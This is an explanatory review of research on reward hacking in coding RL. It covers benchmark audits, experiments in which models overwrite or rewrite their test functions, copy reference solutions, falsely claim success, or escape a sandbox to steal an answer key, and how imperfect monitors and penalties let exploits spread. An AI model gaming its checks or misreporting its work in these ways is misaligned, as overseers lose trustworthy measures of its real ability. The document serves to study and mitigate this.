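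OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description did not mention. The company had picked these problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs, so the sample was bound to contain an unusually large share of unfair tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed.

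In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit of the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, partly by looking at how models had failed. Agents supervised by researchers then judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Both totals include tasks whose tests are too weak and tasks whose tests are too strict. The engineers named weak coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI conducted both audits itself, and its models are scored on these benchmarks.

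*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a separate repair of the same benchmark, supports the general finding. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, about half of them for defects in the grading set-up or environment. In 141 cases, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions didn't state. One task required a list of installed applications, and agents returned "Sample.app" where the hidden test required "Sample". No earlier system had solved this task, but all five systems the team tried solved it after the missing rule was added to the instructions.

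Such repairs show how much of an exploit's potential gain comes from the test rather than the difficulty of the work. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym by having agents write alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in a suspect detail. The tests rejected a reasonable alternative on 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). The team then repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and the base model's passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. On one task, adding one sentence raised the model's passes from zero to seven. An exploit that always worked would have raised the average reward on that task by 1 before the repair and by about 0.125 after it.

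Zhang and colleagues used 512 original tasks for training. Of the tasks the base model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it solved sometimes. In the extreme case, the tests contradict the task description and no honest solution can pass. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts between tests and intended behaviour from recent GitHub repositories. Some benchmarks also contain deliberately created conflicts.

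An unstated requirement doesn't always reduce the pass rate to zero, because a model may know the answer from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not spell out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from release notes in its reasoning.

### Both conditions on the same task

The two kinds of audit can't simply be combined to show how many tasks have both defects. If a quarter of tasks accept a wrong patch and half reject correct ones, anywhere from none to a quarter of all tasks could do both. Zhang and colleagues measured both errors in one training set, but they looked for wrong passes only on tasks they had already cleared of tests that reject correct work. Dan and colleagues list each task under one main defect, which also hides any overlap.

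The overlap probably depends on the type of exploit. A test that requires an unstated name blocks most wrong patches as well as correct ones, so an exploit must supply that name or bypass the test. The original SWE-bench Pro set-up ran the tests in the sandbox that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could score 1 by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", without changing the source code. An exploit like this doesn't depend on what the tests require, so it can work on tasks where the honest pass rate is zero.

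Exploits that rely on weak tests seem to be more common on tasks that models can already pass. Rajan compared the audit with the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. In the initial comparison, submissions passed hackable tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. This gap could mean that weak tests were inflating scores, but randomly chosen sets of tasks produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three mislabelled tasks reduced the original gap to 7.6 points.

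The 28 tasks that the stronger attacker could hack showed a gap of 28.6 points, which random sets of tasks almost never matched. But the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks on which the attacker got any patch to pass, correct or not. The gap therefore mostly reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, and Rajan describes the evidence that weak tests add to it as real but modest.

On average, submissions passed those 28 hackable tasks 63.5% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the rest of the sample. For an average submission, an exploit that always worked would add about 36 percentage points on the hackable tasks, or more if some of the passes already came from exploits. That gain is well below the maximum but not tiny. An exploit would add about 74 points on the other tasks, but the attacker didn't find one there.

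The SWE-Gym audit gives some evidence that weak tests also occur on hard tasks. On the tasks with fair tests, 19% to 36% of passing patches were wrong at every difficulty level Zhang and colleagues measured, including tasks the base model passed only once in eight attempts.

Blocking an exploit measures the overlap more directly. In one round of their repair work, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. If the drop came entirely from the block and not from chance, copying gained a full point on 114 tasks and nothing on the other 237, an average gain of about 0.32.

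An audit can show that a loophole exists, but not that a policy in training would find it. The attackers in these studies had instructions to cheat, and some could read the gold patch or the tests, while a policy in training has only its own samples and their rewards. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO, 57 of the 512 original tasks had unfair tests, and the base model had never solved them. An exploit could have gained almost a full point on these tasks, but all the samples in a group almost always got the same reward, so the policy learned almost nothing from them.

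## Training experiments with planted loopholes

Researchers can test directly whether a model would find a loophole during training. They train it on tasks with a known loophole left open and keep a sound copy of the tests out of its reach. Running each of the model's programs against that copy shows whether the program would have passed without the exploit, so researchers have to guess much less about how much reward the exploit added in each episode.

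### A test function the model can overwrite

*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment in which a model's code could overwrite the function used to test it. The model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and the tasks were medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt named the test function but did not mention that the model could overwrite it.

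Training ran for 200 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. A response earned 0.5 for putting its code in the right format and another 3.0 if the code passed the tests. An incorrect program in the right format with a working exploit therefore earned 3.5, as much as a correct solution. As long as every response in a group earns the format reward, this amounts to a pass/fail reward, because group normalization removes both the constant 0.5 and the factor of three.

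Before training, the model solved the training problems on about 20% of attempts and the test problems on about 12%. An exploit that always worked would therefore have raised the expected score on an average training problem by about 0.8, counting a pass as 1, or by 2.4 points of the actual reward. The researchers had already removed the problems that the model solved in 16 out of 16 attempts, on which an exploit would have gained nothing.

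Only 0.09% of the untrained model's responses used or attempted the exploit. At that rate, a training step of 256 responses contains 0.23 of these on average, or about one every four steps. Exploits that would have earned the reward were rarer still, because the rate includes failed attempts. The estimate may rest on a single response, since the researchers sampled each of the 113 test problems ten times, and one response in 1,130 is 0.09%.

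Even so, the exploit took over in every observed run. By the post's criterion, a takeover occurs when exploits outnumber correct answers, which happened after about 80 to 100 steps. At the initial rate, only about 18 responses would attempt the exploit in 80 steps, so a few early successes probably caused much of the increase in exploits, helped by the large advantage that a lone pass in a group receives.

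After training, the model exploited the loophole on about 79% of attempts at the test problems, compared with about 0% for the untrained model and for a model trained on the same problems without the loophole. The researchers varied the function's name during evaluation, so the trained model was not just repeating a memorized name.

In another 14% of attempts, the model overwrote the test function even though its program was correct, so the exploit didn't increase the reward. In total, about 93% of responses tried to replace the function, and about 15% of those contained a correct program. That 15% is close to the 12% that the untrained model solved, so the trained model doesn't seem to have saved the exploit for problems it couldn't solve.

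Training can reinforce an overwrite that adds no reward, because the overwrite is in the same response as a correct program and shares its reward. Signs of this appeared when a perfect monitor removed every exploit with a failing program from the updates. Overwrites with correct programs stayed in and became more common, and the final model still exploited the loophole on 0.9% of attempts. In some of the runs without a monitor, failing programs later replaced the correct ones, because once the overwrite secures the reward, nothing maintains the skill of writing a correct program.

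The post also reports single runs with other prompts and loopholes, in which the model always learned to exploit the loophole within 200 steps. With one prompt, which explained that the test function checks cases and raises an error if any of them fails, the exploit rate reached only about 21%, although a working exploit still earned the same reward.

### When honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, planted a similar loophole for two other small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Their rewards were the same size, 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more for passing every test. They picked models released before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became standard in training, so that any cheating would come from their own experiment.

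Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests still checked the program's output and the program could not pass them. A failed exploit earned 0.5, the same as any wrong answer. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to attempting the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with checks that could not fail, and exploits soon dominated. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

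The loophole did not change, but the exploit's pass rate rose from near zero to near one while the honest pass rate stayed low. The expected gain therefore rose from roughly nothing to almost a full pass within a few dozen steps. Measured at step 5, the exploit would have seemed worthless.

Wu and Tang argue that exploiting returned because honest reward was scarce in the middle phase. To test this, they trained on easy and medium problems instead. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never went back to exploiting, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. They also capped how many correct responses could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Exploiting returned sooner in both models when the cap was lower.

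The cap is the more informative test because it doesn't change the gain. A correct program still earned 3.5 and a failed one 0.5, but fewer honest successes contributed to policy updates. So how often training reinforces honest work matters, as well as how much more the exploit earns. The easier problems changed both, since they raised the honest pass rate and supplied more honest successes to reinforce.

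After training with the loophole, Phi-4-mini exploited it on 99.9% of test attempts, Qwen3-4B on 79.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. The rate for Qwen3-4B was almost the same as in the LessWrong experiment. With the loophole closed, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole.

Phi-4-mini's gain from the exploit depends on the comparison. Almost none of the programs it wrote would have passed on their own, so the gain is about 0.99 relative to those programs. Relative to the honestly trained copy, it is about 0.85. The first comparison overstates the gain because exploiting made the model worse at writing programs that pass on their own. The gain is large either way in this experiment, but the choice of comparison would matter more on tasks where honest training improves the model more.

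### The same gain with different starting odds

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where honest training does go further. The model must use arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target number. It writes its answer in one file, but it can edit the file that checks the answer or change the stated problem. The reward is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it doesn't, plus a basic reward for format. A working exploit therefore gains a full point on a puzzle the model can't solve.

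Six of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning did not adopt the exploit and got better at the puzzles instead. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The 3B model found its own method, changing the target to a number its expression already produced, and ended up doing so on about 60% of attempts.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the check, as is common practice. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. The cheating solutions made up fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%).

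All the fine-tuned models still had exploit rates close to zero when reinforcement learning began. Several learned to exploit within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in the final evaluation. All of its exploits overrode the checking function, whereas the 3B model had changed the problem. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to exploit, and Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. In a separate test with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, three small models, including Llama-3.2-3B, started exploiting later when 5% of the examples showed cheating than when 10% or 20% did.

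A control run with Qwen2.5-7B separates the size of an exploit's gain from the chance that the model samples the exploit. The researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The loophole was still open and using it still earned a reward of 1, so the only difference was how readily the model tried it. Exploiting stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model came to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

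An exploit that always worked would have gained that model about 0.22 per attempt by the end, much less than on the LeetCode problems. If it had started exploiting early, when its honest pass rate was lower, it would have gained more, and it might never have developed the skill that later made the gain small. This is what happened to the contaminated models, some of which stopped improving at the puzzles and turned to exploiting, while others gave up correct solutions they had already learned to produce.

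### Penalties and the gain they leave

If a monitor detects exploits during training, the researchers can subtract a penalty from the reward. How much an exploit still gains depends on the size of the penalty and on how many exploits the monitor misses. *Steering RL Training* set the penalty equal to the correctness reward of 3.0, so a caught exploit earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure. With a perfect monitor, the exploit gained nothing, and the trained model used it in about 0% of attempts.

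Next, the researchers gave the monitor the wrong label 10% of the time. One of the three runs ended with a high rate of exploiting. Around step 50, the monitor missed a few exploits, which earned 3.5, and training reinforced them. By about step 100, exploits made up roughly 20% of responses. Nine in ten of them earned 0.5 and the rest earned 3.5, so an exploit earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure.

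The post calls this an insufficient penalty. Training reinforces an exploit whenever its average reward after penalties is higher than the average reward of all responses, which is low when correct answers are rare. If 20% of responses are exploits, then ignoring false alarms, an average exploit reward of 0.8 is above the overall average as long as fewer than 8% of responses are correct. Because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, the exploit could still spread on problems the model almost never solved, even if training discouraged it on the others.

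The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would have brought the exploit's average reward down to −0.10. With a monitor that catches 90% of exploits, any penalty above about 3.33 gives the exploit a lower average reward than an honest failure. But the monitor also flags innocent responses, and a larger penalty makes each false alarm do more damage to what the model learns about programming.

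The penalty cut the exploit's average gain over an honest failure from 3.0 to 0.3, and the exploit took over in one run out of three. Without a penalty, it had taken over in every run. This fits the idea that training can miss a small gain, but three runs is a small sample. The gain was also small only on average, since most exploits gained nothing over a failure and a few gained the full 3.0.

The average gain does not predict the results well either. By the same calculation, a monitor that is right 70% of the time leaves an average gain of 0.9, yet exploiting never rose above 20% in the penalty runs with that monitor. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but penalties based on its judgments still worked. Most of its errors were false alarms, and it caught about 85% to 95% of the exploits, which leaves an average gain between 0.15 and 0.45.

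Screening drops flagged responses from the update, which makes rewarded exploits rarer but leaves each one that gets through with its full gain of 3.0. Exploiting rose above 20% in four of the screening runs but in only one of the penalty runs. In one case the monitor eventually removed more than half of the responses, so the few exploits it missed made up most of what was left to learn from.

*Countdown-Code* used smaller penalties, which also worked. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a detected exploit, in the model that had learned to exploit most readily. Even with the largest penalty, an exploit earned 0.25, more than the 0 for an honest failure. All three penalties kept the rate of exploiting below 20% while honest performance kept improving, and the larger ones worked better.

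Such weak penalties were probably enough because the honest pass rate was high. On puzzles that the model can learn to solve 78% of the time, honest work earns 0.78 on average, more than the 0.75 that an exploit earns under the mildest penalty. On LeetCode problems with an honest pass rate of 20%, the same penalty would leave most of the incentive to exploit in place, and even the harshest of the three would leave an exploit earning 0.25, compared with 0.20 for honest work.

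Wu and Tang reduced the gain from exploits without labelling individual exploits. They computed a "shortcut" score from the model's internal activations and used it to discount the reward of responses that scored above their group's average. Phi-4-mini still exploited the loophole on 84.0% of attempts at a discount strength of 1, but on 24.9% at a strength of 2.

The discount formula may explain why the drop was so steep. At strength 1, an exploit that scores one standard deviation above its group's average keeps about 27% of its reward of 3.5, or 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 that an undiscounted failure earns. At strength 2, its reward falls to about −1.6, so exploiting earns less than failing. Exploits that score below their group's average keep their full reward at either strength, which may be why the method never eliminated exploiting.

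Similarly, an exploit can raise reward when checks are infrequent. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which a model answered questions and then reported whether its answers were correct. When audits were rare, the model learned to claim success whether or not it had answered correctly. This was one of four tests in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), which found that models "often" learn to exploit such flaws.

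### Larger models and the problem of discovery

A policy can't learn an exploit that it never tries, so Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) gave its models information about the exploits. Some models got hints in their prompts. Others first trained on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described how the exploits work. The models then did reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's coding environments, learned to use the exploits, and later misbehaved in unrelated tests.

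Outsiders don't know the details of Anthropic's training system, so in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models and explicit rewards. A response earned 1.0 for correctly formatted reasoning and another 4.0 for also passing the tests. A correctly formatted response with a wrong program therefore earned 5.0 if it included a working exploit and 1.0 if it didn't.

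| Experiment | Honest failure earns | Working exploit earns | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | 0.5 | 3.5 | After about 80–100 steps |
| Wu and Tang | 0.5 | 3.5 | From about step 25 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 0, plus format reward | 1, plus format reward | Within 100 steps in several models, after contaminated fine-tuning |
| Golechha and colleagues | 1.0 | 5.0 | Sooner with a weaker KL penalty |

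The tasks were competitive programming problems, and the researchers kept only hard ones, on which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 5% of the time. A reliable exploit would have raised even that model's pass rate by about 95 percentage points. The researchers had started with much easier problems, and exploiting became more consistent after the switch, especially in the more capable models, as one would expect if the size of the gain matters. However, they also changed other things, so the added difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

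With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to exploit under most settings, even though the prompt also included an instruction not to. With the synthetic documents alone, two Olmo models learned to exploit, but OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20b and 120b, did not. The models had learned about the exploits from the documents, but without hints they used them extremely rarely. To get any model to start exploiting, the researchers had to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more attempts at each problem. With both documents and hints, the GPT-OSS models also learned to exploit. The reward for a working exploit was the same in all of these settings.

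In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with loopholes. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily without being given descriptions of them, though Yudelson and Ivanov did aid exploration by adjusting the mix of environments during training. They write that Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting its Claude models to discover exploits without documents or prompting.

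Yudelson and Ivanov don't report reward values or the step at which exploiting took over, but their account gives some evidence that exploits earned more than honest work. Partway through one run, they added a stern instruction never to cheat. Exploiting and reward both dropped for a while, then recovered. In some episodes, GPT-OSS cheated only after trying and failing to solve the problem, which is when an exploit gains the most.

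In their runs, Kimi never found the exploit in SWE-Fixer, an environment for repairing real software, although it learned to exploit other environments. It had been less inclined to cheat from the start, and the researchers had trouble finding good training settings for it. Even after training, both models did little searching in new environments and often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with. In a maze task, the model cheated successfully the few times it found the file with the reward function, but it seldom looked for it.

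*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training in which models rarely discovered the exploits. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier, and put clues to the exploit in the problem descriptions. It trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the training in many ways. The models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

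EleutherAI tracked the difference between the reward the faulty verifier gave and the reward a sound one would have given, which is close to a direct measure of the average gain from exploits. In an example run, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The difference overstates the cheating because it also counts many programs that were honest attempts but had bugs the faulty verifier missed.

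Each exploit that worked could still turn a failure into a pass, so a small gain does not explain the result. The group suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily generalize exploiting from one coding problem to another. A fine-tuning experiment supports this. After training on examples of 13 exploit types, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20b each found about 35% of the exploits of 13 new types when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of them, and Qwen3 fewer than 5%.

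The smaller Qwen3-4B, however, learned to exploit in every LeetCode run, probably in part because the same trick worked on all 992 training problems. *Wrong the Same Way* found that an exploit spreads more easily when it works on more tasks. If EleutherAI's 26 exploit types were spread evenly, each would have worked on only about 29 tasks. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

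### Loopholes chosen in advance

The gains in these experiments are large partly because of how the experiments were designed. *Steering RL Training* notes that the problems had to be hard enough for exploiting to emerge within a reasonable number of steps, and Golechha and colleagues chose hard problems for the same reason. The experiments therefore show what a policy does when an exploit yields a large gain, but not how often exploits yield large gains in ordinary training.

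In most of these experiments, the loophole was also open on every task, whereas an ordinary collection would include sound tasks that discourage the exploit. The prompts can also help the model exploit the loophole by naming the test function or placing clues in the problem description. Wu and Tang state that production systems are not normally set up to let a model rewrite its own tests.

The published takeover times probably also come from setups selected to favour exploiting, because researchers who study it need it to happen and adjust the problems, hints and choice of model until it does. EleutherAI, for instance, continued with GPT-OSS after its Qwen3 runs failed.

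A more recent experiment at Anthropic used no planted loopholes. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's largest, on 80 production environments that Anthropic already knew were exploitable. The model learned to exploit them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, where misbehaving would have gained it nothing.

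These loopholes were accidental, so the experiment is closer to ordinary training than the LeetCode runs are. Qi and colleagues consider it a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that made no serious effort to prevent or detect exploits. But they chose the 80 environments for being exploitable, so the average gain was probably larger than it would be in a normal mix of environments.

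## Training on naturally weak tests

Ordinary training sets seldom let a model rewrite its own tests, but many have tests so thin that some wrong programs pass. Rajan's audit measured how common such tests are and named the experiment still missing, which was to train on broken tasks and on repaired ones with the same amount of computation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a comparison of this kind. (It is a separate study from the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.)

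### The same training with thin and thorough tests

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 tests per task. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, an open coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 of the tasks. A program earned its reward by passing the original tests in half of the runs and the extra tests instead in the other half. Both halves used the same five random seeds, 400 training steps and groups of eight attempts per task.

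Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions, analyses and thresholds before the data existed. Zhang labels the results of the planned analyses "confirmatory" and those of later analyses "exploratory". The exploratory results deserve less trust, because an author who has seen the data can pick the analysis that looks best.

The runs with thin tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, about 59% compared with 50% (exploratory). To see whether this had reduced real ability, Zhang gave all the trained models 292 new tasks and scored their solutions with the extra tests. The models trained on thorough tests scored only 0.20 points higher (confirmatory). The 95% upper bound on that lead was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had registered as the largest acceptable loss.

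That margin is generous. Training improved the models by only about two to three points on new MBPP tasks and less than two on the other new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the benefit. New tasks are also unlikely to reveal a habit of repeating one particular wrong program, because that program answers only the task it was written for. But correctness on the training tasks hardly differed either. In the thin-test runs, 50.0% of attempts passed both sets of tests, and in the thorough-test runs, 50.4% passed the extra tests.

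### What the thin tests let through

A suspect pass is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Suspect passes made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the planned confirmatory analysis showed no upward trend.

Some suspect passes are not accepted errors, because the extra tests also have faults. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang checked all 2,821 suspect passes against written rules approved by a human adjudicator and confirmed that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong code. In the rest, the extra tests rejected correct programs, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a different convention or ran into time and memory limits. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because a few tasks supplied many of the cases. An early version of the rules had put the share at 68.84%, and each later revision could only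 lower it.

Suspect passes made up 8.82% of all attempts in these runs, so confirmed wrong code received full reward in about 4% of attempts. Just 18 tasks accounted for about half of all suspect passes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and flagged 77 tasks where some passes were suspect. During training, 45.9% of rewarded attempts on the flagged tasks were suspect passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks (confirmatory).

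Zhang then registered criteria for a successful replication and repeated the design with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The table below compares the three models and marks results as confirmatory (C) or exploratory (E).

| Result | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss within the 1.5-point margin (C) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
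| Extra share of suspect passes on flagged tasks (C) | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Rank correlation between the audit before training and suspect passes during it (C) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Suspect passes confirmed as wrong code (E) | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Share of suspect passes over training | Flat | Slight decline | Flat |

The high figure for Llama is the least reliable of the three, because Zhang examined that model's programs less thoroughly. On held-out tasks with weak original tests, the Qwen models trained on thorough tests finished 1.60 points ahead, but this exploratory result did not replicate with DeepSeek, where the models trained on thorough tests finished 1.39 points behind.

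Because 400 steps might have been too few, Zhang ran a confirmatory test that trained DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps with three seeds each. The planned measure, the share of groups in which every passing attempt was a suspect pass, did not grow in either model. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a fairly slow rise, but the Llama runs were noisier and had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

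### Full reward without growth

These errors did not spread, which is puzzling because each one received the same reward as a correct program. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one pass, every pass was suspect, so training on those groups reinforced only suspect programs. Suspect passes stayed at about one in seven rewarded attempts, whereas the overwriting exploit in the LeetCode experiment took over after starting in about one response in a thousand.

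Zhang's exploratory explanation is that the thin tests selected mistakes the models already made, and that training did not teach the models to exploit the tests. To check this, Zhang drew new samples from the untrained models on 11 tasks where suspect passes were persistent. The tests let through the same characteristic wrong outputs from these models as from the trained ones. On nine of the 11 tasks, these outputs made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' suspect passes as of the trained models'. Pooling the models differently lowers the count to seven. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single program that passed the tests. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

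This explains where the errors came from, but it only partly explains why they did not become more common, since the LeetCode exploit also existed before training. The two cases probably differ in what the policy could gain by changing its behaviour.

A model that writes a buggy program for a short exercise is usually attempting the task as intended. If three weak tests miss the bug, the program gets a reward of 1, a full point more than a sound verifier would give. But the model gains nothing over an honest attempt, because the buggy program was its honest attempt. To exploit the tests deliberately, the policy would need to write programs that are wrong only in ways the tests miss. Those programs would get no more reward than correct ones, and they would fail more often if the policy can't tell which bugs will go unnoticed. The weak tests therefore raise the average reward without making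 any kind of cheating more rewarding than honest work.

The growth condition from Moya and his co-authors fits this account. Both of its terms shrink towards zero when errors and correct answers move the model's parameters in the same direction. A correct program and one that misses a single edge case share most of their text, so an update that makes one more likely usually makes the other more likely too. Overwriting a test function looks quite different from solving a problem, so training can more easily favour one over the other.

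Short training may also have contributed. The 2,821 suspect passes were 8.82% of all attempts in five runs, which implies about 32,000 attempts, or 6,400 per run. In groups of eight, that is 800 groups for 250 tasks, or about three groups per task. A wrong program that works on only one task therefore had about three chances to be reinforced, or six in the 800-step runs, while an exploit that worked on every task could have been reinforced in all 800 groups. Even 6,400 attempts might have been too few for such an exploit, since the LeetCode exploit needed between 20,000 and 26,000 to take over.

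Small models may also be unable to exploit thin tests deliberately. A more capable model might guess which few cases the tests for a short exercise are likely to cover and write a program that handles only those. The same strategy would work on many tasks and might earn more reward than honest work on the hard ones. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks. The study also has only one human author, and language models wrote and ran much of the analysis, so an independent replication would be useful.

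### A shortcut that works on every task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a weak verifier that accepts the same trick on every task. In the benchmark, a model is given facts about some trains, such as the colours of their cars, and told whether each train goes east or west. The model must find a general rule for the direction, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and write it as a short logic program.

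Many different programs can express the same rule, so verifiers for such tasks commonly check only whether a program labels the listed trains correctly. A program that lists every eastbound train by name, starting with "train0 goes east", passes this check without containing a rule. The researchers detected such answers by renaming all the trains and cars and running each program again, which makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

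Each model gave one answer per task on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows results for the hardest 250 tasks. Its last column is the sum of the first two and gives the pass rate under the weak check.

| Model | Found a rule | Passed only by naming trains or cars | Total passing the weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
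| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Under the weak check, GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, would outscore the largest on these tasks. It found a rule on only 3% of them, so listing labels probably turned a failure into a pass nearly every time. On the easiest 250 tasks, it found a rule 99% of the time and never listed labels; doing so would have gained it almost nothing. Across all the models, more than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the benchmark.

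Some of the answers were disguised. On one task, GPT-5 wrote an apparent rule that was only a long series of alternatives, each naming a particular car. Like a plain list, it passes with the original names and fails after the renaming.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never used it. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI's training methods are not public, so the researchers had to presume which of its models were trained this way. Two OLMo-3 models that were certainly trained with verifiable rewards showed no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, used the shortcut on 13 of 1,000 tasks. This is consistent with training gradually reinforcing the shortcut, but the number is small.

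A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with seven billion parameters, on these tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the weak check and the other using the strict check, which renames the objects. In the weak-check run, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. The weak-check score then kept rising while the strict-check score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. If the reward was all or nothing, about 35% of attempts were by then passing only because of the shortcut. In the strict-check run, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the two differed only in the check used for the reward.

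Nobody had added a way to tamper with the grader, and checking labels is a normal way to grade such tasks. The result still resembles the experiments with planted loopholes more than it resembles Zhang's, because a model that has learned to list labels on one task can do the same on any other. This works without identifying the verifier's specific flaw on each task, and the chance of passing hardly depends on how difficult the real rule is. The expected gain is therefore close to 1 minus the honest pass rate, and every success reinforces the same behaviour.

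By contrast, a model can't use an overlooked edge case in a string-processing exercise to pass an arithmetic exercise. The two verifiers might accept the same number of wrong answers but affect training very differently.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt the verifier support this distinction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also trained on MBPP, using Qwen3 8B. Each time a task came up, they randomly decided, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of attempts. Error rates up to 20% lowered performance by less than one percentage point. At 30%, the final score on new tasks was about two points lower than with correct results, and from 40% it fell substantially. Both Zhang and the survey *Checking the Checkers* cite the study as evidence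 that training tolerates an error rate of about 15%.

These figures are averages over a few runs and 90 validation problems, and the intervals around them allow for larger losses. At 20%, for example, the true loss could be as much as 2.9 points. The reward was the share of tests passed, so it was graded rather than pass/fail.

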